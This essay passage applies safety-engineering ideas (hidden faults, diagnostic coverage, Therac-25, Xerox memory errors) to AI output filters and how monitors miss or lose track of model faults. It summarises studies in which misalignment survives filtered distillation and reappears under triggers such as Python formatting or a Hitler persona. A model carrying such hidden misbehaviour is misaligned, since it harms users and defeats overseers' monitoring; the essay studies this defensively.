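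Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, contrasts this with driving through Paris in the rush hour, where a driver sees the result of a mistake at once and can correct it. He argues that finding hidden errors sooner improves safety more than making them rarer. It is also often much easier than building a better part, which matters because in the engine formula halving the failure rate quadruples the time to disaster, while halving the repair time only doubles it. On the 777, a limit of three days from the first failure would have shortened the delay of more than 1,500 days by a factor of about 500, and no manufacturer could hope to make accelerometers 500 times as reliable.

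Both writers generalised from experience and accident reports. Accident reports cover systems whose decayed defences led to disaster, so they can't show how often such decay does no harm.

### Does the comparison fit AI models?

An AI model's weights stay the same until the company changes them, so a tendency to falsely accuse town councillors of crimes is as strong on the first day as on the thousandth. Because the model does not wear out, it has no equivalent of the 6,000 hours in the engine formula.

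A model's faults are also systematic. Copies of a part protect against physical faults because the copies fail at different times. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies do not protect against a design defect that reliably appears, so protection requires separately designed versions. Saltzer and Kaashoek write that three copies of the same buggy program will probably all give the same wrong answer. They add that even separately written programs tend to share mistakes, because programmers have similar training. A second draft from the same model is even less independent than a separately written program.

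The third difference is that a filter checks the model's work, whereas a spare engine does the same job as the one that failed. A filter can recognise a false biography without being able to write a true one. More importantly, blocking bad drafts doesn't use up the filter. After its 990th block it is just as likely to catch the next bad draft, whereas an aeroplane has less protection after each engine failure. If the model produces three times as many bad drafts, users receive three times as many bad outputs, rather than the nine times that a squared formula would suggest.

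A well-filtered fault may not be safe to leave in a model indefinitely, because the traffic, the uses and the filter can change.

Engineers already treat checkers for machine learning as a form of fault tolerance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys them under that heading, mainly for autonomous vehicles and robots. But engineers measure checkers differently from spare parts. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: the safety gained compared with the unmonitored model, the hazard that remains compared with a perfect model, and the loss of availability. In the earlier example of a million drafts, if every bad draft counts equally, the gain is 990 bad drafts stopped, the remaining hazard is 10 delivered, and the loss is 999 acceptable drafts blocked. If the model produces three times as many bad drafts,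 the gain rises to 2,970, so a company that judged its filter by the harm it prevented would see better results as its model got worse.

The 777's software error is a closer parallel to a model's fault than the broken accelerometers. The defect was in the design from the first version, and it did no harm while other software suppressed it. Then someone changed the other software without knowing that it was suppressing the error. A model's bad tendency can likewise persist behind a filter.

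### What accumulates behind a filter

The simplest way for a fault to reach users more often is for traffic to grow. Suppose a fault produces one bad draft in ten million, and the filter misses one in a hundred of those bad drafts. Users will then receive one bad output per billion drafts on average. At a million drafts a day, that is one every three years, nearly. At 100 million drafts a day, it is one every ten days, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed.

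New uses can activate faults that old uses left dormant. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe how engineers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built a computer called MAXC in the early 1970s from a new and unproven memory chip. They added error correction as a precaution. MAXC never reported a memory error, so they used the same chips in their next computer, the Alto, with error detection but no correction. The Alto ran perfectly for months. Then the centre installed a new text editor, which filled the memory with far more varied patterns than earlier programs had, and the Alto began to report frequent memory errors.

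The engineers looked again at MAXC only then. Its circuits could report every error they corrected, but the software had been logging only the errors they could not correct. Once the engineers logged the corrections too, they found that the chips had been failing occasionally and the circuits had been correcting the errors. Those unlogged corrections had kept the record clean, which had persuaded the engineers to do without error correction.

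A filter can also miss failures that arise when a model is put to a new use. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI coding agents wrote monitors to detect when their own programs for playing the video game Seaquest were failing. Each agent first saw up to three recordings of its program failing after a change to the game. The monitors missed 4 per cent of failures under the kinds of change the agent had seen and 19 per cent under other kinds. Part of that gap arose because the other kinds were harder to begin with, as monitors written without any examples missed 28 per cent of failures under those changes and 18 per cent under the rest. The examples still helped less with unfamiliar changes, and the 19 per cent rises to 24 if three sessions that produced no monitor are counted as missing every failure. A chatbot is very different from a game, but designers face a similar problem when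 they tune a filter on a chatbot's past bad drafts.

A filter can lose recall because the model has improved. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned driving program and a separate safety monitor. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could make the program safer on its own but the whole vehicle less safe. For example, a model might produce 1,000 bad drafts, of which the filter misses 10. If retraining cuts the bad drafts to 100, but these are subtle and the filter misses 20, users receive twice as many bad outputs even though the model has improved. The simulation was an initial exploration, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

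Reliance on the filter accumulates too. *Risk management in a dynamic society* argues that people tend to use up an added safety margin, so it helps less than its designers expected. *Beyond Normal Accidents* agrees with the sociologist Charles Perrow that redundancy "encourages risk taking". A company whose delivered outputs look clean might drop a human review, or let an agent send e-mails without approval. Both claims come from industrial safety, and how far they apply to AI companies is a matter of judgement. But the effect of an outage is easy to calculate from the earlier figures. If a filter that stops 99 per cent of bad drafts breaks for one hour, it lets through as many as it would normally miss in 100 hours.

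Filters can break without anyone noticing. The Alto's successor had error correction again, and its memory appeared to work flawlessly. About two years later, someone discovered that neither error correction nor detection had ever worked in a quarter of each memory card. Similarly, when a filter blocks fewer outputs, the model may have improved or the filter may have broken.

Finally, a single filter can hide several kinds of fault at once. One model might invent crimes, mix up patients' names and recite private addresses, but users rarely see these problems because the filter stops nearly all of the drafts that contain them. Extra faults don't weaken the filter, but they increase the harm that a mistake with it could cause. If the company loosens the filter because customers complain about false blocks, all three problems can reach users on the same day. Replacing the model removes the faults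 only if its successor does not inherit them.

The greatest danger is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats both a component and its safeguard. Northwest Airlines paid its telephone company for backup cables to keep its flight computers connected. In March 2000 a contractor bored through a conduit that turned out to hold both the main cables and the backups, and the airline cancelled about 125 flights. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how much shared causes can matter. If ten safety measures each fail one time in ten, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai analyse methods of making models safe, mostly through training, and do not cover monitoring, but the same arithmetic applies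 to a model and its filter.

The model and the filter could fail together in the earlier example of the town councillor. A filter trained on data similar to the model's would also have almost no facts about her, so it would have no better grounds for calling the prison sentence false. Suppose a million drafts include 1,000 bad ones, 10 of them about obscure people like her, and the filter misses those 10 but stops the other 990. Its recall is still 99 per cent, but the block log contains no bad drafts about obscure people. A developer who fixed every fault in that log would still deliver the same 10 accusations.

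## What happens when a filtered component is reused

A filter protects people only in the products that run it. When a company puts the same model into another product, it may omit the filter or choose a weaker one, and its users then encounter faults that users of the old product rarely saw. The company's decision can seem reasonable because the model had a good record with the original filter in place.

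Removing a filter with recall r multiplies the bad outputs that people receive by 1/(1 − r). At 99 per cent recall, the increase is a hundredfold, the same as during an outage, but permanent. At 99.9 per cent, it is a thousandfold. A better filter therefore gives the model a cleaner but more misleading record, and is more dangerous to remove.

Suppose reviewers read 30,000 delivered outputs and find nothing wrong. By a common statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000, are bad. But that is the rate after filtering. If the filter catches 99 per cent of bad drafts, as many as one in 100 of the model's drafts could be bad. A product team that reused the model without the filter and relied on the reviewers' figure would expect at most 100 bad outputs in its first million, but could get 10,000.

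The increase would also be uneven. In the earlier example of 900 invented accusations and 100 wrong dates, removing the filter would double the number of wrong dates that reach users and multiply the number of accusations about a thousandfold. A team that relied on past complaints would prepare mainly for wrong dates instead of accusations.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The best-documented case of a lost safeguard comes from cancer treatment. In the early 1970s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, began building radiation machines together. Their Therac-20 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Its computer made the machine more convenient to use, but the hardware could work without it. The machine also kept its interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam from turning on in unsafe conditions.

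AECL then designed the Therac-25 to rely on the computer from the outset. Its engineers adapted software from the older Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the company decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware interlocks and relied on software to perform many of their functions.

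The main hazard was a mismatch between the beam and the equipment in front of it. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because the part that evens out the X-rays absorbs so much of them. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. If the beam runs at X-ray strength while the turntable is set for electrons, the patient receives a massive overdose.

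The software allowed this. After the operator entered a treatment, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steer the beam. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons during that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to match the correction, but another part kept the old beam settings. The program apparently did not check for this mismatch.

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" when she meant "e", quickly corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 units delivered out of 202. She was used to such stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads of radiation. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same mistake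 and correction led to a fatal overdose for another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, heard about the problem and tried to reproduce it on a Therac-20. He failed at first, but two months later he connected it to shutdowns the centre had seen ever since it acquired its machine. Whenever a new class of students started training on the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. Borger realised that new students make many kinds of mistake and correct them in unusual ways. He experimented and found that certain sequences of edits were associated with blown fuses,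 and that the software error from Tyler was the cause. He told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which notified other Therac-20 users in December 1986, eight months after the second Tyler overdose.

On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because protective circuits independent of the software kept the beam from turning on. Everyone in the room could still see the failure, because the machine shut down. But a blown fuse did not show which keystrokes had led to it, and with no patient hurt there was little pressure to find out. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*, nobody recognised the Therac-20's software problems until after the Therac-25 accidents because the interlocks had prevented injuries.

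It is less clear how far AECL relied on the Therac-20's good record when it dropped the interlocks. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 assumed that extensive testing, including use "under field conditions", had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. However, Leveson and Turner report that AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, so the manager would have had no reason to ask about the fuses in Chicago. There is no sign that anyone studied the older machine's failures and judged them acceptable. The company seems to have had a more general faith in software that had already been used.

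The program that was tolerable in one machine was lethal in the other. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because people have used it extensively. They write that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

Removing a safeguard also exposes errors that nobody has found yet. In January 1987, a different software error caused a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, to give another patient a massive overdose. A counter that could not go above 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. AECL eventually added a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The Therac-20 had always had this kind of protection. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces standard hardware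 interlocks, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### MAXC and the first Alto

Unlike AECL, the designers of Xerox's Alto consulted a record, MAXC's log of memory errors. The log was empty, but it left out every error that MAXC had corrected.

An empty log of that kind is weak evidence. Saltzer and Kaashoek model a 32-bit memory word in which each bit independently has a small probability p of being wrong. The chance of exactly one wrong bit is about 32p, and the chance of two is about 496p². If p is one in a million, a billion reads will produce about 32,000 single errors, all of which the code corrects, and an average of about 0.5 double errors. A log of uncorrectable errors would more likely than not be empty, although the same chips without correction would have returned wrong data about 32,000 times.

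The real chips did not follow this model, because their errors were not random. Certain sequences of reads and writes probably created too much electrical noise somewhere on the chip. Early Alto programs imitated a typewriter and rarely produced those sequences. Bravo, the text editor that exposed the problem, drew lines, buttons and icons as well as text, and about half of the memory was used for the display. No estimate based on the earlier programs would have predicted the error rate under Bravo.

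The Alto's designers had kept one parity bit for every 16 bits of memory. A parity bit reveals that one bit has flipped but not which one, so the computer can report the error but not repair it. Errors that MAXC would have corrected therefore became visible failures, which was inconvenient but led the engineers to the cause. Without parity, the Alto would have misbehaved at random, and people would probably have blamed its programs. Butler Lampson, one of the designers, suggests that this helps explain why makers of personal computers often leave out parity checks, since people blame the hardware when a machine reports memory errors.

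Similarly, a company that wants fewer false blocks in a new product can stop the filter from blocking but leave it running and recording. Users lose the protection, as the Alto's users did, but the company finds out what the filter had been stopping.

### OpenAI's goblins

A verbal habit in OpenAI's models contrasts with both machines, because people could see it and therefore looked for its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52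 per cent, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

The creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they clustered in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

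The cause was reinforcement learning, training in which a model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

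OpenAI attributes the wider spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The company then reused its models' answers as training examples, which made later answers more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics.

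The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the habit immediately, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. The company also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the creature references.

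The Codex instruction influences the model before it generates output, so it is not an output filter. Like a filter, though, it is part of a product and does not change the model's weights.

OpenAI doesn't mention an output filter in its account, so what follows is inference. If a filter had deleted every "goblin" from ChatGPT's responses before delivery, users would not have seen the word or complained about it, and counts based on delivered text would not have risen. The drafts would still have contained the word, and GPT-5.5 would have learned the habit from any drafts that OpenAI reused as training examples. People might then have seen it for the first time in a product that used GPT-5.5 without the filter.

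Somebody must notice the goblins before writing a filter against them, which weakens that story. Developers would more likely have added a word filter after the first count, when the habit looked minor, and it would have removed the main reason to keep looking. The filter might also have helped, because a log of blocked words, sorted by personality, would have pointed to Nerdy straight away. A filter for two words would also have left mentions of pigeons in the output.

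Goblins are also unusually easy to count. An invented prison sentence has no telltale word.

### Removing bad outputs during training

A fault can pass from one model to the next through training. Two studies from 2026 suggest that removing the bad outputs from the training data can fail to prevent this, and that a model can pass the usual tests while keeping the fault. Both studies examined changes to training, and neither tested a filter on a deployed product.

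Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, started with ordinary, mostly safe models. They trained one copy of each, the teacher, on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Another copy of the original model, the student, wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token in those answers. Training then moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

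In one version of the experiment, a separate model judged the student's answers and removed the harmful or incoherent ones, 15 to 20 per cent of the total, before the student could learn from them. The researchers then measured how often each student gave coherent but harmful answers.

| Student | Harmful answers without filtering | Harmful answers with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.3% | 39.6% |
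| Qwen | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Filtering made almost no difference, probably because the teacher's probabilities differ slightly from a well-behaved model's even on harmless text, and the student learns from those differences. In a related experiment, students imitated answers written by the teacher after the judge had removed the bad ones. This is closer to what a company would do if it trained a new model on an old one's delivered outputs. The Llama student still gave harmful answers 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for its teachers.

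Changing the teacher worked much better. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, without filtering, the students returned almost to their original behaviour. The prompts also mattered. A harmful teacher passed on far less when the prompts were maths problems instead of general questions. On one set of tests, the Llama student's rate was 24.5 per cent instead of 67.2 per cent. The experiments used fairly small models and deliberately corrupted teachers, and each student began as a copy of the same model as its teacher. The effect might be weaker if a company's next model starts from different weights.

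*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for a related problem. Models trained to write code with hidden security holes often begin to misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The remedies were mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected.

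All three made the models look much better on standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but the misbehaviour came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. Another model was trained on 20 per cent recipes for poisonous fish dishes and 80 per cent harmless recipes without fish. It never misbehaved when a user was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

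Some remedies worked better than others. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's misaligned answers fell to 0.41 per cent even with the Python instruction. Adding an instruction during training gave less consistent results. In one experiment, the researchers used this method to stop models from adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, and the models almost never did so when given no instruction. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, "adopt an unexpected character", nearly all the answers gave Hitler as the model's name. In some runs, the models also did this at high rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

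Dubiński and colleagues consider the remedies worth using because triggered misbehaviour also became rarer, but they describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to other models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training data can greatly reduce the resulting misalignment.

The triggers matter for reuse because a new product brings new prompts. A company that tests a model as a chatbot and then builds it into a coding tool will start sending it requests for Python, just as Bravo brought new patterns to the Alto's memory. If the coding tool doesn't include the chatbot's filter, the company loses that protection when it knows least about how the model will behave.

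### How a model loses its filter

A model often loses its filter without anyone deciding to remove it, because the company offers the model through another interface. A university's check on its assistant's answers about academic policy protects the people who use that assistant, but the same model behind another website has whatever filter that site's builder installed. OpenAI's instruction about goblins was part of Codex, so it did not affect programs that used GPT-5.5 outside Codex.

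Giving a model tools can have the same effect within a single product, because a filter on its messages may not check its tool calls. If the chatbot that invented the councillor's prison sentence gains access to an e-mail account, developers can infer very little about its e-mails from its clean record in conversation.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the filter. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model without it, even if the developer publishes a filter alongside the weights. The developer also loses the block log, because the drafts now appear on other people's machines. If a hidden fault emerges, the developer can't withdraw the copies, whereas AECL could send its customers new interlocks.

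A company's employees may write code, grade other models or produce training data with a model that lacks the safeguards customers get. The goblins spread through training data that OpenAI's models had written. A company may also offer the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added, so Fable's delivered outputs are a poor guide to how Mythos behaves unless Anthropic also counts the outputs that the safeguards stopped.

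A filter can lose much of its effectiveness when a developer reuses it on a successor model. The new model may inherit a fault but express it in different words, which a filter tuned on the old model's drafts could miss. GPT-5.5 shows that a habit can persist in a new model even after the developer removes the feature that produced it, though a company that finds the cause early enough can remove that cause from the next round of training.

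Developers of AI models have an advantage over AECL because they can switch off the filter in a test and send the bare model thousands of prompts without hurting anyone. This would show how the model's drafts differ from its delivered outputs before a new product depends on the model. But the testers have to be sure they are testing the bare model, which the outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5 could not take for granted. They also need prompts like those the new product will receive.

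## Measuring how many failures a filter reveals

Recall, the share of bad drafts that a filter stops, measures how well the filter protects users. It doesn't measure how much developers learn about failures, because a filter can stop a bad draft without anyone being told. Safety engineers use a separate measure, diagnostic coverage, for how much is detected and reported. Developers still need to know a filter's recall, because nobody can report a bad draft that the filter missed, but recall is surprisingly hard to estimate.

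### Diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. These systems can sit idle for years, so they can break without anybody noticing. Engineers call a failure dangerous if it stops the system from doing its job, and safe if it makes the system act when there is no need. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, points out that the label depends on the use. For example, a valve that won't close has failed dangerously if closing it prevents the accident, but safely if opening it does.

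Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = λDD / λD

Here λ is a failure rate, usually per hour. D stands for dangerous, and DD stands for dangerous and detected. The remaining dangerous failures, whose rate is λDU, stay hidden until someone tests the system or an emergency occurs.

The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), guidance from an industry group, derives the fraction of time that these hidden failures leave a system out of action. If engineers test the system every T hours, a failure can happen at any moment between two tests, so it lasts T/2 hours on average. With λDU failures an hour, the system is out of action for about λDU·T/2 of the time. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system is broken when somebody needs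 it. The approximation assumes that failures are rare, repairs are quick and the tests find every failure.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one every 11 years, and engineers test the system once a year (every 8,760 hours).

| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ | 0.044 |
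| 60% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.018 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0044 |

Raising the coverage from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the probability to a quarter without making any part more reliable. Testing four times a year at 60 per cent coverage would have the same effect. Either change would move the system up one level from the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, which covers probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1.

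The table leaves out detected failures because someone normally repairs them within hours. At 90 per cent coverage and with eight-hour repairs, they add only about 0.00007 to the probability. But if nobody responds to the alarm with a repair or shutdown before the yearly test, detected failures last as long as hidden ones, and the probability goes back up to 0.044. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* describes coverage as the fraction of dangerous failures that are detected "and thus may be acted upon".

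Some failures escape both the automatic checks and the regular test, and remain until someone replaces the equipment. The same formula applies, with the equipment's service life in place of T. Suppose the automatic checks find 90 per cent of dangerous failures, the yearly test finds another 9 per cent, and the last 1 per cent stays hidden for a service life of 20 years. That 1 per cent adds about 0.009 to the probability, more than twice as much as the 9 per cent. A fault that neither the filter nor the developer's tests can detect would likewise remain until the developer replaced the model, and longer if the next model inherited the fault.

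Rules for cars and aircraft treat hidden failures as a separate problem. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls a fault latent if it can cause an accident only in combination with another fault, no safety mechanism detects it, and the driver does not notice it within a set time. The standard sets stricter targets for latent faults in more dangerous functions. US and European rules for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to shorten the time they stay hidden. The rules add further conditions where a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Under the guidance to these rules, a failure remains latent until the flight crew or maintenance staff know about it, even if the aircraft's own systems have detected it.

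### From valves to filters

In the earlier example of a million drafts, 1,000 were bad and the filter stopped 990 of them, a recall of 99 per cent. If nobody receives a report of those blocks, developers can't act on any of the 990 failures, so the filter's diagnostic coverage is zero.

Engineers accept automatic responses to a detected failure, such as shutting down a plant. For the user, it is fair to count a block as a response of this kind, and the coverage is 99 per cent. But developers can overlook a block more easily than a plant shutdown, because a filtered chatbot carries on with the next question, whereas someone has to find the cause of a shutdown before restarting the plant.

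For developers, coverage is the recall multiplied by the share of stopped bad drafts that reach someone who can act on them. If reviewers read one block in ten, coverage is about 10 per cent. Sampling at that rate still reveals most common faults, because a single fault usually spoils many drafts and a reviewer may need to see only one of them, but it leaves most rare faults undetected. A fault behind 30 blocked drafts has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the sample, compared with 10 per cent for a fault behind only one.

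Only the ratio applies to models as well as valves. The formula λDU·T/2 describes hardware that breaks at a random time and stays broken until somebody repairs it, whereas a model's faults are systematic. Lundteigen notes that engineers count many systematic failures in their rates anyway, because people often repair the damage without removing the cause.

To calculate coverage for hardware, engineers list every way each part can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and mark whether a check would detect it. In Lundteigen's worked example, which uses invented figures for a small communication circuit, dangerous failures occur 7.60 times per billion hours and checks detect 7.44 of them, so coverage is 97.9 per cent. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, so developers have to estimate recall from examples.

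### Estimating recall

Because the block log leaves out the bad drafts that the filter missed, developers need another way to estimate recall.

Developers can feed the filter drafts they know are bad and count how many it stops, a method called fault seeding. The idea comes from radar surveillance, where operators watched a screen for unidentified aircraft for eight hours at a time. The system added fake aircraft to keep the operators alert and to measure how many each of them missed. In the 1970s, programmers began planting bugs in software in the same way. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 that weren't planted, the program probably had about 50 bugs of its own, of which about 10 remain.

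If a filter stops all of 300 seeded drafts, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that its recall is at least about 99 per cent, because a filter with exactly 99 per cent recall would stop all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To be equally confident that recall is at least 99.9 per cent, they would need about 3,000 drafts without a miss. If three of the 300 get through, the best estimate of recall is 99 per cent, but the developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it is above about 97.4 per cent.

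These figures apply only to drafts that resemble the seeded ones. A fake aircraft on a radar screen looks exactly like a real one, but a tester who invents 300 false accusations will probably choose familiar names. The filter might stop all 300 and still miss the accusation against the councillor.

Reviewers can instead read a random sample of what the filter let through. This covers failures that occur in real use, but at the earlier rates a sample of 10,000 would contain only 0.1 bad outputs on average. Reviewers can improve their odds by reading outputs that the filter almost blocked. Suppose the filter gives each draft a suspicion score, and 8 of the 10 bad drafts it misses in a million are among the 10,000 delivered outputs with the highest scores. Reviewers who read those 10,000 would find all 8. The other two had low scores and could be anywhere in the rest, so reviewers also need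 a random sample to have any chance of finding failures like them. Reviewers must also be accurate. If they wrongly flag one acceptable output in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 will produce about 10 false findings and, on average, only 0.1 real ones.

A second detector gives another estimate. Suppose the filter catches 80 bad drafts, a different detector running on the same drafts catches 60, and 48 of them are the same. The filter has caught 48 of the second detector's 60, or 80 per cent. If it catches 80 per cent of all bad drafts, there must be 100 in total:

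80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together, the two detectors caught 92 of the estimated 100 bad drafts, so about 8 got past both. The calculation assumes that being caught by one detector doesn't change a bad draft's chance of being caught by the other. If the detectors tend to miss the same failures, the estimate is too low. For example, if there were another 50 accusations against obscure people that neither detector could recognise, the counts of 80, 60 and 48 would stay the same. The developer would still calculate a total of 100 when it was really 150, and would think recall was 80 per cent when it was 53. The estimate is too high if the detectors specialise in different failures, or if reviewers fail to remove false alarms, which the two detectors are less likely to share. The method also requires the blocked drafts, because the second detector has to check them too.

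Finally, developers can run the model on test prompts without its filter, have people label the drafts, and then run the filter on those drafts. This tests the filter on bad drafts the model produced rather than ones a tester made up. However, if one draft in a thousand is bad, 100,000 prompts yield only about 100 bad drafts, and somebody has to find them without relying on the filter. If the filter then misses one of the 100, its true recall could be as low as 95 per cent. Developers can get more bad drafts by choosing provocative prompts, but the filter's recall on those prompts may differ from its recall in ordinary use.

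### When a filter reports nothing

A filter that blocks nothing for a month may have stopped working. In Xerox's Alto 2, the successor to the Alto, error correction did not work in one quadrant of each memory card for about two years, though the cards had passed their acceptance tests. In service, the machines rarely corrected an error and never detected a double error, so Xerox's engineers first concluded that the chip makers had solved their problems.

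Saltzer and Kaashoek add that the chips really had improved, which made a low error count believable. The unprotected errors were also easy to miss, because a wrong bit often makes no difference, and when it does, people may not notice or may blame something else.

Sorting the corrections by quadrant would have revealed the defect. If errors are equally likely in all four quadrants, the chance that a particular working quadrant has none of the first 11 is about 4 per cent. Developers can sort a filter's blocks by language, topic or product version in the same way and investigate any large group with no blocks. They would not notice the problem from the total alone, since it would fall only slightly if the filter stopped working in one language out of many.

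Deliberately giving the filter a bad draft is a better test than checking for a heartbeat, a regular message that many programs send to show they are still working. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that a program can fail and still send heartbeats while doing nothing else. The bad draft shows whether the filter still blocks and whether the block reaches the log.

Both the safeguard and the record can be missing without anyone knowing. In June 1999, about 43,000 e-mail messages disappeared from a system at the US National Archives. The contractor responsible for backing them up had never done so, and staff had not checked that the copies existed. Nobody could work out what had gone wrong because the audit logs had been switched off for slowing down the system.

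### A program and its checker

Even a careful measurement of recall is valid only for a particular model and its users. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies systems in which one program does the work and another checks it. Popov and Strigini observe that engineers argue fiercely over whether writing several versions of the same program is worthwhile, but accept checkers as obvious good practice, partly because a checker can be much simpler than the program it checks. They find that checkers are at least as difficult to assess as multiple versions.

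One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of an angle, with a checker that rejects answers above 1, the largest possible sine. The checker would catch every mistake from a faulty program that always answered 7 but none from one that always answered 0.5, so its recall would be 100 per cent with the first program and zero with the second.

A filter's recall also depends on what users ask. Suppose people ask a chatbot 5,000 questions about famous people and 5,000 about obscure ones. The model writes 50 bad drafts about the famous people, and the filter catches them all. It writes 450 about the obscure people, and the filter catches 60 per cent, or 270. A developer who averages the two recall figures, 100 and 60 per cent, gets 80 per cent and might expect the filter to miss 100 of the 500 bad drafts. It actually misses 180, so its overall recall is 64 per cent.

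Popov and Strigini describe this mistake in general terms. The share of all questions that end in an undetected failure is

average failure rate × (1 − average recall) − covariance

where covariance measures whether the failure rate and the recall rise and fall together. In the example it is negative, because the filter is weakest on the topic where the model fails most often, and subtracting a negative number raises the total from 1 per cent to 1.8. If the filter were strongest where the model was weakest, the covariance would be positive and the simple average would make the filter look worse than it was. A developer who doesn't know the sign can't even treat the simple average as a cautious estimate.

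The same dependence limits what seeded tests can predict. Popov and Strigini compare two kinds of experiment. Engineers can test how well a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same type. Faults become more frequent but their mix stays the same, so the result should hold in normal use, unless new faults arrive before the computer has dealt with earlier ones. Researchers test how well a program copes with its own bugs by planting artificial ones, which may not resemble the real ones, so in principle recall in real use could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Replaying ordinary users' prompts through an unfiltered model is more like using stronger radiation, and writing bad drafts by hand is more like planting bugs.

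According to Popov and Strigini, researchers who distrust the exact results of such tests often still trust them to rank products, but the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose filter A catches 99 per cent of invented accusations and half of wrong dates, while filter B catches 90 per cent of both. In a test with 900 invented accusations and 100 wrong dates, A catches 941 errors and B catches 900. If real users encounter 900 wrong dates for every 100 invented accusations, A catches 549 of those 1,000 errors and B catches 900.

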